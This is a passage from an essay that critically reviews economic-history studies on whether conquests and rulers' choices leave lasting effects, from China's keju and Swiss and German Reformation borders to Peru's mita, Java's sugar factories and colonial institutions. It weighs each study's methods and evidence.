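The examinations still affected local levels of schooling in 2010. *Long Live Keju! The Persistent Effects of China's Civil Examination System* (Chen, Kung and Ma, 2020) counts how many men from each of 278 prefectures gained the *jinshi*, the highest qualification, under the Ming and Qing dynasties (about 1368 to 1905). It compares these counts, adjusted for population, with how long people in the same places had spent at school by 2010. A doubling of *jinshi* per 10,000 people led to an 8.5% increase in years of schooling, or about eight extra months where people would otherwise average eight years. The paper attributes the effect to factors including attitudes that families passed on, local educational facilities and social ties.

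The result is plausible, but it doesn't measure how much difference the Confucian victory made. Every prefecture in the study had the same examination system, so comparing them can't detect any influence that was equal across China. The bombing studies have the same limitation. The extra schooling also doesn't show that Confucian beliefs survived. If the Han had favoured Mohism and later dynasties had examined candidates on Mohist texts, successful prefectures might still have ended up with more schools and more ambitious parents.

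Spatial correlation is also a worry. Successful candidates came disproportionately from the lower Yangtze and the southeast coast. These regions were already rich and still are, and their neighbouring prefectures share rivers, ports and markets.

Research on business has produced conflicting results. Li and Wang (2022) found in *Understanding the long‐term effects of Keju* that people in prefectures with many *jinshi* are less likely to be entrepreneurs today, as we might expect where families had long preferred official careers. The economist Xiangyu Shi reports in a working paper that the examinations increase innovation and business creation today. Both could be right if fewer people in these places start firms but those who do start more of them, or bigger ones. More likely, the results depend on the choice of data and methods, and we should not put much weight on either.

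Shi also found that the benefits were clearest after the economic reforms that began in 1978. In the Ming and Qing periods, the examinations had drawn talented people away from science and technology. If that is correct, the measured effect of the habit of study grew when the economy began to reward it, and studious people who would once have become officials could become engineers. The influence did not, in that case, fade steadily over time.

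### The Communist attack on the old elite

The Communists tried to destroy inherited advantage directly. During land reform, which ended in the early 1950s, officials sorted rural households into classes such as landlord, rich peasant and poor peasant. They took land from landlords and gave it to poorer families, and local meetings often ended in beatings or killings. Children inherited their family's label, which could keep them out of good schools and jobs. During the Cultural Revolution (1966–1976), the government suspended the national university entrance exam, and Red Guards attacked teachers, families with "bad" class labels and anything they associated with the old culture.

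*Persistence through Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) combines newly digitised archival records from the revolutionary period with recent census and household survey data to compare the descendants of the pre-revolutionary elite, mainly landlords and rich peasants, with those of other families. In the short run, the revolutions largely eliminated the differences in wealth and education between the two groups, as intended. But the differences reappeared among the grandchildren, and those from elite families earned 17% more than those from other families. A later version of the study puts the income gap at 16% and reports that the elite's grandchildren also completed over 11% more years of schooling.

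The grandchildren were also less averse to inequality, more individualistic, more favourable to markets and education, and more likely to believe that hard work leads to success. These are roughly the attitudes that the Cultural Revolution had tried to remove. Alesina and colleagues argue that families passed on skills and values at home, and that ties between relatives survived and helped families recover.

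This is better evidence about transmission within families than most persistence studies offer. Rich families usually stay rich partly because they leave property to their children, but land reform had taken most of that property away. However, the evidence can't separate the effects of upbringing from those of inherited ability, and people with higher incomes may like markets because they have done well out of them. The comparison also leaves out families who fled abroad or whose members died without descendants, and we don't know how they would have changed the average.

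The 17% figure is the size of the gap after the revolution, not the share of the old advantage that returned. Before the revolution, landlords lived on rents from land that others worked, so their advantage over a poor peasant was probably far larger than 17%. The revolution did not remove the whole gap, but it may have permanently removed most of it.

The recovery came after the government changed its policies. It restored the university entrance examination in 1977, began market reforms the next year, and soon afterwards stopped using most class labels. Families who still valued study could now benefit from it. The old elite may have been too resilient for even a very violent government to eliminate, or it may have recovered because the government stopped suppressing it. The study cannot show which explanation is right, since no part of mainland China continued the old policy. Either way,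 three decades of coercion were not enough to make the result last once the coercion ended.

### The party's rule and its programme

The Communist Party is still in power 77 years after its victory, whereas East Germany's communist party lost power after 40. Its early programme ended much sooner. The government began merging farms into giant communes in 1958 and had dismantled nearly all of them by the mid-1980s. It then allowed private businesses on a scale that Mao Zedong, the party's leader until his death in 1976, would have regarded as a return to capitalism. In 1981 the party formally condemned the Cultural Revolution.

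No foreign power forced these changes. Mao had chosen successors and removed several of them, but within a few years of his death, leaders who disagreed with him about the economy were running the country. This fits MacAskill's point that rulers could not determine their successors' values. It also suggests that it would be hard to predict what a Chinese victory in AI would make permanent, since the party kept its monopoly on power and its official Marxism while abandoning much of its original program.

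The Communist Party ran a national campaign against Confucius in the early 1970s, but its leaders now quote him with approval. In an interview with China Books Review (2026), Bell points out that Chinese law requires people to support their elderly parents financially, and that Hong Kong gives a tax break to those who live with theirs. He attributes both to the Confucian value of filial piety, which Chinese families still discuss constantly and some find oppressive.

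The laws are weaker evidence of Confucian survival than the family arguments. The Communists' Marriage Law of 1950, which abolished arranged marriage, already gave children a duty to support their parents. A poor state with few pensions had practical reasons for such a rule, and Pennsylvania has a similar one despite little Confucian influence there.

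## Religions imposed by conquerors and princes

Chinese rulers rewarded people for learning Confucian texts, but rulers in sixteenth-century Europe went further and decided which form of Christianity their subjects would practise. Where neighbouring rulers chose differently, researchers can compare the two sides of the border.

### Bern's conquest of Vaud

The dukes of Savoy ruled the region north of Lake Geneva until 1476, when the Swiss defeated Savoy and its ally Burgundy. The eastern half of the region then went to the city republic of Fribourg. When Protestant ideas spread in the 1520s, Fribourg's magistrates stayed Catholic, while those of nearby Bern adopted the new faith. Villagers under either city had little say in their religion, and when Bern conquered what is now the canton of Vaud in 1536, it made the people there Protestant.

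The case is useful because these communities did not choose their religion. Elsewhere in Switzerland, communities may have chosen theirs for reasons that still affect their politics. Mountain districts, for example, earned money by sending men abroad as mercenaries, a trade the Protestant reformers wanted to end. Basten and Betz (2013), in *Beyond Work Ethic*, therefore compared only municipalities in this formerly Savoyard region. They looked at national referendums, in which people on both sides of the border vote on the same question under the same federal law.

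A 2009 draft of the study, *An exogenous shock to culture, and its causal effect on Preferences*, describes eight of these votes. Four concerned redistribution, including proposals to lower health insurance contributions for the poor and to cut unemployment benefits. The other four concerned state intervention in markets, such as rent controls and subsidies for ecological farming. The draft leaves out votes that mixed issues, such as a 2002 proposal to cut benefits for asylum seekers, which might have measured attitudes to foreigners rather than to redistribution.

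The published study also covers votes on leisure. It finds that, more than four centuries after the conquest, Protestantism reduced support for more leisure by 14 percentage points, for redistribution by 5 and for state intervention by 7.

These figures estimate the difference between a wholly Protestant municipality and a wholly Catholic one. The actual gap at the border is smaller, because by the late twentieth century people of both faiths lived on both sides. The researchers used a "fuzzy" border comparison, which divides the jump in votes at the border by the jump in the share of Protestants. If that share rose by 50 points and support for leisure fell by 7, the estimated effect would be a fall of 14 points.

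Any other difference at the border would also count as an effect of religion, and with those numbers the division would double it. There are several such differences, since Bern governed Vaud until 1798, and Vaud and Fribourg have been separate cantons with their own schools, taxes and parliaments since 1803. Language is less of a worry because it would tend to hide the gap. French-speaking Swiss tend to vote for more time off than German speakers, and Vaud is French-speaking while Fribourg has a German-speaking minority.

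Wealth is a more serious problem. *The Protestant Ethic Reexamined* applies the same method to nineteenth-century census data and finds that Vaud industrialised faster than Fribourg. If Bern's conquest made Vaud richer, and richer people vote against redistribution, the votes would differ even if no Reformed teaching had survived. The 2011 European Central Bank version of Basten and Betz's paper found no robust effect on average income, but later versions report that the Protestant side is richer.

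Basten and Betz put more weight on doctrine. Catholic teaching treated poverty largely as a misfortune that others had a duty to relieve. Reformed Protestants believed that God had already decided whom to save, and were more likely to see poverty as a sign of his disfavour or of laziness. This difference could explain votes on redistribution, but the estimate for those votes is the smallest of the three. It also changed between versions of the paper, from 3 points in 2011 to 7 in 2012 and 5 in the published version. The leisure estimate was much steadier, at 13, 12 and 14 points.

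There is therefore fairly good evidence that the conquest still affects how people vote, at least on leisure, but weaker evidence that Reformed beliefs are the reason. Bern's magistrates wanted obedience and what they considered correct worship, so any effect on modern votes about the length of the working week was unintended.

### The princes' choices and the Nazi vote

The Holy Roman Empire was made up of largely self-governing territories in modern Germany and much of the land around it. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg let its princes choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their territories. Subjects who objected could leave. At first a new prince could mean a new religion, and the Palatinate went back and forth between Lutheran and Calvinist rulers. The Peace of Westphalia (1648) largely stopped this by restoring the religious map of 1624. When the ruler of Saxony became a Catholic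 in 1697 to win the Polish crown, Saxony stayed Lutheran. The princes' choices lasted partly because rival powers had agreed to limit what later princes could change.

The religious map still mattered to how Germans voted in the last years of the Weimar Republic, their democracy from 1919 to 1933. Spenkuch and Tillmann (2018), in *Elite Influence?*, found that a district's religious make-up predicted its Nazi vote far better than any other social or economic characteristic. Catholics were much less likely than Protestants to vote for the party. In *Who voted (and didn't) for Hitler, and why?* (2017), they describe how mainly Catholic regions stayed loyal to democratic parties during the Depression while Protestant voters abandoned theirs.

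Catholic and Protestant districts differed in other ways, so in their 2014 working paper Spenkuch and Tillmann used the princes' choices after 1555 as an instrumental variable. A Catholic prince might also have left different schools or a different economy, but they report that the result holds even if such side effects were sizeable. Catholic districts also lay in a few large blocks, mostly in the south and west, which makes spatial correlation a further concern.

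The evidence about how the effect worked is more convincing. Catholic bishops warned their parishioners against extremist parties, and the Church had long pressed Catholics to vote for the Zentrum, the Catholic party. Spenkuch and Tillmann found no religious gap in Nazi voting in regions where Catholics had not responded to that pressure. They also examined villages whose priests openly sympathised with the Nazis, and concluded that the Church's influence had limited the party's rise. If so, Catholics resisted much more because of what their clergy were telling them at the time than because of what their ancestors had believed in 1555.

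A duke who stayed Catholic in 1555 might have been thinking of his soul, his alliances or the Church's land, but no prince could have foreseen that his choice would reduce the Nazi vote. That effect depended on Germany uniting under Protestant Prussia, Catholics building their own party, millions of ordinary people gaining the vote, and the bishops opposing Hitler. The bishops withdrew their general warnings against the Nazi Party in March 1933, days after the Zentrum's deputies had voted to give Hitler dictatorial powers. In Slovakia a Catholic priest, Jozef Tiso, led a state allied with Germany. The princes had helped determine which Germans would listen to Catholic bishops, but not what the bishops would say. Their influence therefore persisted without meeting MacAskill's third condition, that its value be predictable.

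The political meaning of the old boundaries has since changed. *Legacies of the Reformation* (Ortiz-Covarrubias, 2026) uses a border comparison and finds that historically Catholic municipalities in Germany still support the centre-right Union parties more than historically Protestant ones do. Christian politicians founded the CDU, the larger of those parties, after the Second World War partly to bring Catholics and Protestants together.

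### The Arab conquests

In the century after Muhammad's death in 632, Arab armies conquered lands from Spain to Central Asia. They seldom forced people to convert. Non-Muslims paid a special tax, and in most places it took centuries for the majority to become Muslim. The Arab empire eventually broke up, and in 1258 the Mongols killed the caliph in Baghdad. But within forty years the Mongol ruler of Iran had become a Muslim. As in China, the new victors had adopted the beliefs of the people they ruled.

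In *Democratic Change in the Arab World, Past and Present*, Chaney (2012) investigated whether the conquests also left a political legacy. He scored 160 countries for democracy in 2010 on a scale from 0 to 1. Countries with a Muslim majority scored 0.31 lower on average than others. Once he controlled for conquest and Arab League membership, the gap associated with a Muslim majority shrank to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant. A fully conquered country scored 0.39 lower than one that was never conquered. Iran and Uzbekistan, which were conquered but are not Arab, also lacked democracy, while Albania and Indonesia, which have Muslim majorities but which Arab armies never conquered, did not. Chaney concludes that neither Islam nor Arab culture is the main obstacle to democracy.

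Chaney uses "Arab conquest" as shorthand for the share of a country's present territory that Muslim dynasties ruled in 1100. The share counts only if Muslims still ruled at least half the country in 1900. The measure therefore includes Turkey, though Turkish dynasties, not Arab ones, took most of it. Chaney left out places like Spain, parts of which Muslims ruled for nearly eight centuries, because they had lost the relevant institutions long before. That is reasonable for his purpose, but the study can't show how often the effects of a conquest last, because it excludes the conquests that later victors reversed.

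His explanation begins with armies of slaves, which rulers in the region used widely from the ninth century onward. The soldiers had no ties to the local population, so rulers who commanded them did not need the support of local landowners. The landowners lost their power, and religious leaders became the only check on the ruler. Kings in western Europe paid their soldiers with land instead, and these landholders gradually became nobles who could resist the king. Merchants and towns gained independence by playing king, nobles and Church off against one another, and parliaments developed. In Egypt, slave soldiers regained power after the Ottoman conquest of 1517 and kept it until Napoleon arrived in 1798. Local elites stayed in place in the Balkans under the Ottomans, and in Indonesia, where Islam spread by conversion.

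If Chaney is right, the first conquerors did not choose this legacy either, because slave armies became common about two centuries after Muhammad's death. The evidence for his explanation is also thin. Conquered countries have larger governments, fewer trade unions for the size of their economies and laws less favourable to lending, as his theory predicts, but he calls this part of the analysis preliminary.

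The gap in democracy has not gradually shrunk either. It was about 0.2 in 1960, when his comparison of developing countries begins, and it grew after 1990 because other countries became democratic faster. A similar study of 1800 would have found almost no gap, because there were hardly any democracies then. An old difference in institutions may have begun to matter for democracy only when other countries gave ordinary people the vote.

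In one of two comments published with the paper, the economist George Akerlof found the story persuasive and offered England as the opposite case. English kings needed their barons' help to raise an army, so the barons could extract concessions such as Magna Carta. The example helps illustrate the argument, but a single country picked because it fits is a weak test of it.

The political scientist Lisa Blaydes, who had worked with Chaney on slave armies, was more critical. Chaney had to rely on ten conquered countries outside the Arab League to separate the effects of conquest from those of Arab culture. About 280 million people in those countries lived under relatively democratic governments and 140 million under autocracies. When Blaydes weighted countries by population, the estimated effect of conquest shrank and was no longer statistically significant. She also pointed out that Chaney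 had not shown that conquered regions used slave armies more than other Muslim regions did, and that the spread of Islamic values from the Arab heartland might have had the same effect.

Weighting by population is not clearly an improvement, because Chaney's theory is about states, and a large state is not better evidence than a small one. Her point about the four former Soviet republics among the ten countries is harder to answer. She notes that Chaney would have reached a different conclusion if they had remained part of the Soviet Union. They came out of the same dictatorship in 1991, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and communist rule could explain their autocracies without the seventh-century conquests.

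In the discussion that followed, the economist Bradford DeLong suggested that deserts, which produce little for a ruler to tax, might explain both the conquests and the lack of democracy. Chaney answered that Botswana, Namibia and Mongolia are dry democracies that escaped conquest, but he conceded that no unconquered country in his sample was as dry as Saudi Arabia.

Later events have mostly gone the way Chaney feared. He expected democracy to have a better chance in Tunisia than in Egypt or Yemen. Egypt's army took power in 2013 and Yemen fell into civil war, while Tunisia remained democratic until its president suspended parliament in 2021. Turkey, home to about a quarter of the 280 million people in Blaydes's calculation, has become much more autocratic. But an explanation based on values would fit these events about as well as one based on slave armies.

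### Why religions last and how they change

Bern lost Vaud in 1798, the Holy Roman Empire ended in 1806, and the caliphs' empire had ended centuries earlier, yet the religions they left behind survived. One reason is that parents teach religion to young children at no cost to the state. Clergy also train their own successors, and for centuries many lived on tithes or income from donated land, so they could continue when the government that had installed them fell.

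Laws on apostasy and marriage also helped these religions last. Classical Islamic law made leaving the faith punishable by death. It let a Muslim man marry a Christian or Jewish woman, and their children were Muslims, but a Muslim woman could not marry outside the faith. Lawful mixed marriages could therefore only add to the number of Muslims. The Catholic Church long required couples of mixed religion to promise to raise their children as Catholics. Small differences in the share of children who keep their parents' faith compound over generations. About sixteen generations have passed in Vaud since 1536. If 99% of each generation had kept the faith, 85% of the original share would remain, but if 90% had, only 19% would.

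A determined later victor could still remove a religion. In 1492, Spain's Catholic rulers took Granada, the last Muslim kingdom in Spain. They forced the Muslims who stayed to convert, and their successors expelled most of the converts' descendants between 1609 and 1614. Bohemia was largely Protestant in 1618, but the Catholic Habsburgs crushed its rebellion in 1620 and made it Catholic again within a few generations. Vaud never faced a comparable campaign to restore Catholicism.

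A religion can keep its name while its teaching changes. In both Catholicism and Islam, political views have changed more than prayers. In 1864 Pope Pius IX condemned the idea that Catholicism should no longer be the only religion of the state, but in 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared that everyone has a right to religious freedom. Muslim jurists accepted slavery for more than a thousand years, but every Muslim-majority state has now abolished it in law.

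People who share a religious label can also differ greatly in how much it affects them. Becker and Voth (2023), in *From the Death of God to the Rise of Hitler*, found that the Nazis won more votes where Christianity had only shallow roots, which they traced to the geography of medieval conversion and the strength of pagan practices. Their evidence is geographic, so it raises the usual concerns about spatial correlation, which surveys of individuals partly avoid. Rapp, Traunmüller and colleagues (2014), in *Moral Politics*, found in surveys taken after 13 Swiss votes on moral issues that practising a religion mattered for how people voted, while merely belonging to one did not play the same role. Torgler, Stadelmann and Portmann (2013) found that voting recommendations still influence the Swiss, and concluded that religion matters even in a secularised society.

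This seems to conflict with the border study, which found differences between places where many people rarely go to church. But that study was mainly about economic questions, and attitudes to work could have become local customs that people learn from neighbours of any faith or none. The 2009 draft by Basten and Betz cites research on Germany which found that Catholics and Protestants were no less likely to vote differently from each other in 1983 than in 1953, though religious practice had declined. A habit that began with a religion may outlast the belief that produced it, at least for a few decades.

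The Protestant label itself is now fading in Switzerland. By 2000 only about 40% of Vaud's people were Protestant and about a third were Catholic, partly because of immigration from southern Europe. Nationally, Protestants fell from nearly half the population in 1970 to about a fifth in the early 2020s, while people with no religion rose from about 1% to a third and became the largest group. No conqueror or prince ordered this change, and a decay rate based on the four centuries before 1970 would not have predicted it.

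## European colonial rule after independence

Economists who study colonial rule have mostly looked for legacies more material than religion, such as who owned the land, where the roads went and how well the law protected property. Some of these appear to affect incomes today. Political scientists who compare the governments of former colonies have found differences that faded within decades.

### The mita in Peru

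The mines at Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, held the largest silver deposits in the Spanish Empire. By the 1570s epidemics had killed so many indigenous workers that wages had risen and production had fallen. Spain's viceroy, Francisco de Toledo, responded with the mita, a system of forced labour that lasted from 1573 to 1812. More than 200 indigenous communities had to send a seventh of their adult men to work at Potosí or in the mines at Huancavelica, which supplied the mercury needed to extract the silver. Some men travelled 1,000 kilometres each way.

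Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, compared communities on either side of this region's border. Those inside all owed the same share of their men, while those outside owed none. Much of the border follows the steep edge of the Andes, where the climate and population also change, so Dell studied only the stretch that cuts across the mountains in southern Peru. Altitude and ethnicity are about the same on both sides there. The exempt districts were farthest from the mines, where transporting workers and enforcing the system cost more.

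In the early 1570s, just before the mita began, Spanish officials inspected the region and set each district's tribute according to what they thought it could pay. Those amounts barely differed across the future boundary, which suggests that Spain did not single out richer or poorer districts for the mita.

In 2001, nearly 190 years after the mita ended, households in the former mita districts consumed about 25% less than those in exempt districts. Stunting was also about 6 percentage points more common there among children aged six to nine, 40% of whom were stunted across the region.

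The stunting result is more reliable than the consumption result. It is based on the heights of more than 100,000 schoolchildren, whereas the consumption survey covered only about a quarter of the districts. When Dell controlled for location in the most flexible way, the estimated fall in consumption stayed about as large but was no longer statistically significant. Dell's study also failed Conley and Kelly's tests for spatial correlation.

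### From forced labour to bad roads

Dell traces much of the present poverty to a land policy that seemed to favour the villagers. Owners of haciendas, large estates with a resident workforce, did not want to give up their workers for a year of mita service. Colonial officials therefore discouraged haciendas in mita districts and protected the villages' communal land. In 1689 the average mita district had one hacienda, and Dell estimates it would have had about 11 more without the mita.

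That protection disappeared soon after the mita did. In 1821 Peru abolished communal landholding but gave the peasants no enforceable titles. Over the next century, aspiring landowners took much of their land through the courts or by violence, and rebellions and cattle rustling spread. Outside the mita boundary, estate owners had held secure titles since the seventeenth century and had the political connections to get roads built. The government broke up the haciendas after 1969, but the roads remained. In the early 2000s, paved roads reached 40% of the exempt districts and 18% of the mita districts. Farmers in mita districts are also less likely to sell any of their crops.

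Dell offers the link between landowners and roads as a hypothesis. The differences in land, roads and markets are well documented, but a border comparison cannot show that one caused the next. Peru's first modern road-building campaigns began in the 1920s, and the government built many of the region's roads in the 1950s. Much of today's gap in living standards may have opened then, more than a century after conscription ended.

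Migration may also explain part of the gap. Men could escape the mita by abandoning their land and moving to an exempt district. Parish records from 1689 show that 52.5% of people in a sample of exempt districts had ancestors whom the state had assigned to live elsewhere, compared with 35% in mita districts. Carpio and Guerrero (2016), in *Migration as a channel of persistence*, found that mita districts still have 47% fewer surnames, as we would expect if few outsiders had settled there. If the strongest or most skilled people were the most likely to flee, exempt districts benefited at the expense of mita districts, and the gap at the boundary would overstate the damage to the region as a whole.

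Some of the mita's effects have faded and others have not:

| Outcome in mita districts, compared with exempt ones | Earlier gap | Later gap |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rural people living on haciendas | about 20 points lower around 1845 | about 12 points lower in 1940 |
| Schooling | about 0.2 years less in 1940, when the average was under half a year | no clear difference in 2001 |
| Blank and spoiled ballots | 10.7 points higher in 1989 | no difference in 2002 |
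| Household consumption | about 25% lower in 2001 | around 30% lower in the years to 2019 |

The ballots measure support for, or fear of, Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement that urged people to sabotage the 1989 local elections. The difference in these ballots disappeared within ten years of the movement's defeat. The gap in schooling closed as Peru provided schools almost everywhere.

*The Influence of Colonial Institutions during Economic Booms and Distributional Policies* (Agüero and Campanario, 2023), the source of the last figure in the table, adds 18 more years of household surveys to Dell's data. Peru's income per person doubled during this period, but the consumption gap stayed near 30%, so it widened in money terms. With about 25 times as many households, the estimates also remained significant under the flexible method, while those from the 2001 survey alone had not. This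 does not answer Conley and Kelly's objection, because more households in the same valleys are not independent evidence about the valleys.

New cash payments to poor families did more than growth to narrow the gap. They reduced the income gap from 34.4% to 28.7%, and the difference in poverty rates among the poorest households disappeared. Among households whose head was born in the 1990s, Agüero and Campanario found no significant difference in income. They take this as evidence that present policy can undo colonial harm. It may be, but these household heads were at most 29 when the data ended, and a gap could still open later in their careers.

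Dell estimated that the mita, a colonial system of forced labour, lowered literacy in 1876 by about two percentage points, when only 3.6% of people in the region could read or write. Arroyo Abad and Maurer, however, found no difference in literacy in either 1876 or 2007 between indigenous settlements that had faced forced labour and those that had not.

A gap that looks stable over 18 years may not be permanent. If the effect had a half-life of 200 years, a 30% gap would shrink only to about 28% in that time, a change too small for the surveys to detect.

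### Sugar factories in Java

The Dutch also used forced labour in Java, but the places where they organised it are now richer than similar places nearby. From the early 1830s through the 1870s, under the Cultivation System, the Dutch made peasants grow sugar cane for the colonial government. Cane is heavy and has to be processed soon after harvest, so they built 94 water-powered factories in the countryside. Each took its cane from villages within about four to seven kilometres. The Cultivation System also covered coffee and other crops, and at its peak it supplied over a third of the Dutch government's revenue.

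A factory needed a river, flat land and enough distance from the next factory, and many sites would have worked equally well. In *The Development Effects Of The Extractive Colonial Economy*, Dell and Olken (2018) therefore drew up 1,000 alternative arrangements of factories on suitable sites. If land along rivers were simply better for business, places near the imaginary factories would have prospered too.

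Consumption per person is about 10% higher within a few kilometres of a real factory than it is more than 10 kilometres away, even after subtracting the small difference around the imaginary factories. Men near the real factories are about 18 percentage points less likely to work in agriculture. MIT's *The complex effects of colonial rule in Indonesia* adds that areas within a kilometre of a factory have twice the railway density of similar places farther away, and that their residents have had an extra year of schooling on average.

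These gains have outlived the sugar industry that produced them. Java's sugar exports collapsed in the Great Depression, and Indonesia now imports large amounts of sugar. Dell and Olken's main results also exclude old factories with a modern one nearby. The colonial factories sold their low-grade sugar locally, which probably attracted other food businesses, and many food businesses are still there. The Dutch also built roads and railways to carry the higher-grade sugar to the ports.

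Dell and Olken think this explains much of the difference from Peru. In Java, the Dutch had to build industry and transport in the places where they forced people to work. Peruvian conscripts left home to mine silver elsewhere, and landowners outside the mita region got the later roads.

But the comparison of factory sites does not show that forced labour itself made Javanese villages richer, because it measures the effect of living near a factory. To study the coercion, Dell and Olken compared villages that had to grow cane with villages just outside the factories' catchment areas, which is a closer parallel to the mita study. People in the villages that had to grow cane are better educated than their neighbours, but on living standards the paper reports only that they are no poorer.

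The schooling may be a by-product of how the Dutch ran the system. They relied on village heads, who responded by bringing more land under village control. Those villages still have about 10 to 15% more public land than others, and the income from it may have helped pay for schools.

Neither comparison shows whether Dutch rule made Java as a whole richer or poorer. Olken told MIT that nobody can say what would have happened if the Dutch had never come. The gains went mostly to later generations, and villagers at the time complained of abuse so often that the Dutch government held a major investigation.

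### Lasting effects with unpredictable signs

Someone who had known in 1812 that the mita's effects would last two centuries could easily have guessed wrong about what they would be. Dell finds that people near the old great estates are better off. The mita districts had few such estates and had kept their communal land. Many economic historians would have counted this in their favour, since Engerman and Sokoloff, in a well-known theory, attribute Latin America's poverty to its unequal distribution of land. Dell points out that secure small farms of the North American kind were never an option in Peru, where the practical alternative to a powerful landlord was an exploitative state with nobody to restrain it.

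Like the German princes' effect on the Nazi vote, these effects fail MacAskill's test of predictability, and the victors did not intend them. Spain wanted silver and the Netherlands wanted revenue, and each got what it wanted for as long as it ruled.

Spanish culture spread less completely than Spanish power. In 2001, nearly 470 years after the conquest, about two-thirds of households near the mita boundary still mainly spoke an indigenous language, usually Quechua.

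### Settler mortality and institutions

*The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2001) makes the most influential argument that colonial institutions still determine incomes. The three economists shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics partly for this line of work. Europeans settled in large numbers where they could expect to survive, as in New England or New Zealand, and wanted the same protection for their property that they had at home. Few settled where malaria and yellow fever killed most newcomers, as in much of West Africa, and colonial powers set up states there to extract resources. Both kinds of institution tended to survive independence, and countries where governments might seize investments stayed poor.

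Rich countries can afford better courts, so a correlation between institutions and income would not show which caused which. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore used the death rates of early European settlers as an instrumental variable for institutions, which they measured by the risk that a government would expropriate private investment. Malaria could bias this method's results because it still makes people ill and so could lower incomes directly, though they argue that the diseases that killed settlers were far deadlier to newcomers than to adults who had grown up with them.

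In their 2000 working paper, Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that differences in institutions explained about three-quarters of the differences in income per person between former colonies. Once they accounted for institutions, countries in Africa or near the equator were no poorer than others.

The economist David Albouy (2012) challenged the mortality figures in a comment on the article. He pointed out that 36 of the 64 countries had no rate of their own. Acemoglu and colleagues had assigned them rates from other countries, often on mistaken or conflicting evidence. The figures also mixed deaths among labourers, bishops and soldiers, and soldiers die faster on campaign than in barracks. Albouy argued that the choice of figure for each country favoured the hypothesis.

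When he corrected for these problems, the link between mortality and institutions was no longer robust. That undermines the estimate, because the method divides mortality's effect on income by its effect on institutions. If the effect on institutions might be zero, the estimate could be almost any number.

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) replied in the same issue of the *American Economic Review*. They objected that Albouy had dropped all the Latin American data and much of the African data, almost 60% of the sample, even though plenty of information exists on European deaths in both regions. They also said that he had been inconsistent about which rates came from campaigns, and that even modest corrections undermined his claims. In an earlier version, *Hither Thou Shalt Come But No Further*, they had agreed that a few countries had extremely high death rates, but reported that limiting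 those countries' influence strengthened their results.

The two sides seem to be describing the same data. Albouy regards dropping 36 of the 64 countries (56%) as removing guesses, while his opponents regard it as throwing away most of the evidence. If the borrowed rates were merely imprecise, they would usually hide a real relationship rather than create a false one. Albouy's more damaging charge is that the errors are skewed in one direction, which readers can judge only by checking each country's sources.

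Auer (2007) instead predicted settler mortality from a geographic model of disease. This avoids the disputed records but makes the other difficulty worse, because the geography that produces disease may affect income in several ways.

The broad contrast between Australia and West Africa holds whichever mortality estimates are used, but it is still uncertain how much of the contrast is due to institutions. European settlers also brought schooling, technical skills and trading connections, and a country-level comparison can't easily separate the effects of these from the effects of the settlers' laws.

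The answer also depends on which years are compared. Broadstreet's *Time-varying persistence* discusses a related finding by Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson that the colonies with the densest populations in 1500, a sign of prosperity then, had the lowest incomes by the late twentieth century. Their explanation is that secure property began to matter much more once industrialisation rewarded investment. A researcher who compared 1500 with 1650 might have concluded that rich places stay rich.

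### Britain's democratic advantage

Britain left elected parliaments in many of its colonies. In *British colonialism and democracy*, Lee and Paine (2019) found that former British colonies were considerably more democratic than other countries immediately after independence, but that the difference had largely disappeared by the post-Cold War period.

Most of Britain's colonies in Asia and Africa became independent between the late 1940s and the late 1960s, so their democratic advantage over other former colonies lasted roughly 25 to 45 years. If three-quarters of it had gone after 40 years, for example, its half-life was 20 years. Such a gap can close because former British colonies become less democratic or because the others become more democratic. Ghana, a former British colony, became a one-party state in 1964, seven years after independence. Benin, a former French colony, voted its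 long-serving ruler out of office in 1991.

Lee and Paine argue that neither a superior British culture nor different colonial institutions can easily explain this pattern, because the effects of either should have lasted longer than one generation. Their later book, *Colonial Origins of Democracy and Dictatorship* (Cambridge University Press, 2024), focuses on politics in the ruling countries. Officials of less democratic powers feared that elections in the colonies would encourage demands for autonomy and set a precedent for the opposition at home. British colonies were therefore more pluralistic in some periods, but the difference narrowed when other powers, especially France, became more democratic.

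The book also gives a less flattering account of settlers. They were good at securing elected assemblies because they had strong lobbies in Europe, could cripple a colony's economy by withdrawing from it, and sometimes threatened to revolt. But their legacy was mixed, since institutions that protected settlers' property could also help them take property from others. White minorities in South Africa and Southern Rhodesia had parliaments for decades and used them to keep most black people from voting.

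### Whether the findings conflict

Economic legacies may outlast political ones, because a coup can end a constitution overnight, whereas a road attracts businesses that then lobby for better roads. The mita gap was still there after two centuries, while the British advantage in democracy had mostly gone after four decades.

Robbert Maseland's *Is Colonialism History?* (2018) finds that colonial history explains a shrinking share of the differences between African countries in both economic development and institutions.

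Colonial history can explain a shrinking share of the variation between countries even if its effect stays the same size. Suppose it gives half the countries in a region a 10-point advantage on some index, and other causes produce a standard deviation of 5 within each half. Colonial history then explains 50% of the variation. If civil wars, oil discoveries and good or bad governments later double that standard deviation to 10, colonial history explains only 20%, although the advantage is still 10 points. Lee and Paine's result is stronger evidence that the effect faded, because the difference itself shrank.

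Maseland compares African countries with one another, whereas Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson's settler-mortality study includes the United States and Australia as well as tropical Africa, and its largest contrasts are between those groups. Colonial history could explain much of the gap between Australia and Nigeria but very little of the gap between Botswana and Zambia. The settler-mortality study also measures incomes only near the end of the twentieth century, so it cannot be used to test the decline that Maseland found.

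In the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the settlers' descendants became the majority and kept control of government after rule from London ended. The strongest cases of lasting institutions in the settler-mortality study are therefore places where the victors never left. Most Portuguese settlers fled Angola and Mozambique around independence in 1975, and both countries soon became one-party Marxist states.

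## The defeat of the Confederacy and the end of Reconstruction

In 1865 the United States won the American Civil War, completely defeating the Confederacy, the eleven Southern states that had seceded to protect slavery. The victors never left the conquered territory, but they lost control of much of what happened there. Slavery never returned as a legal institution. The victors also gave Black men the vote, but Southern states took it away for most of a century.

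### The victors' programme and its reversal

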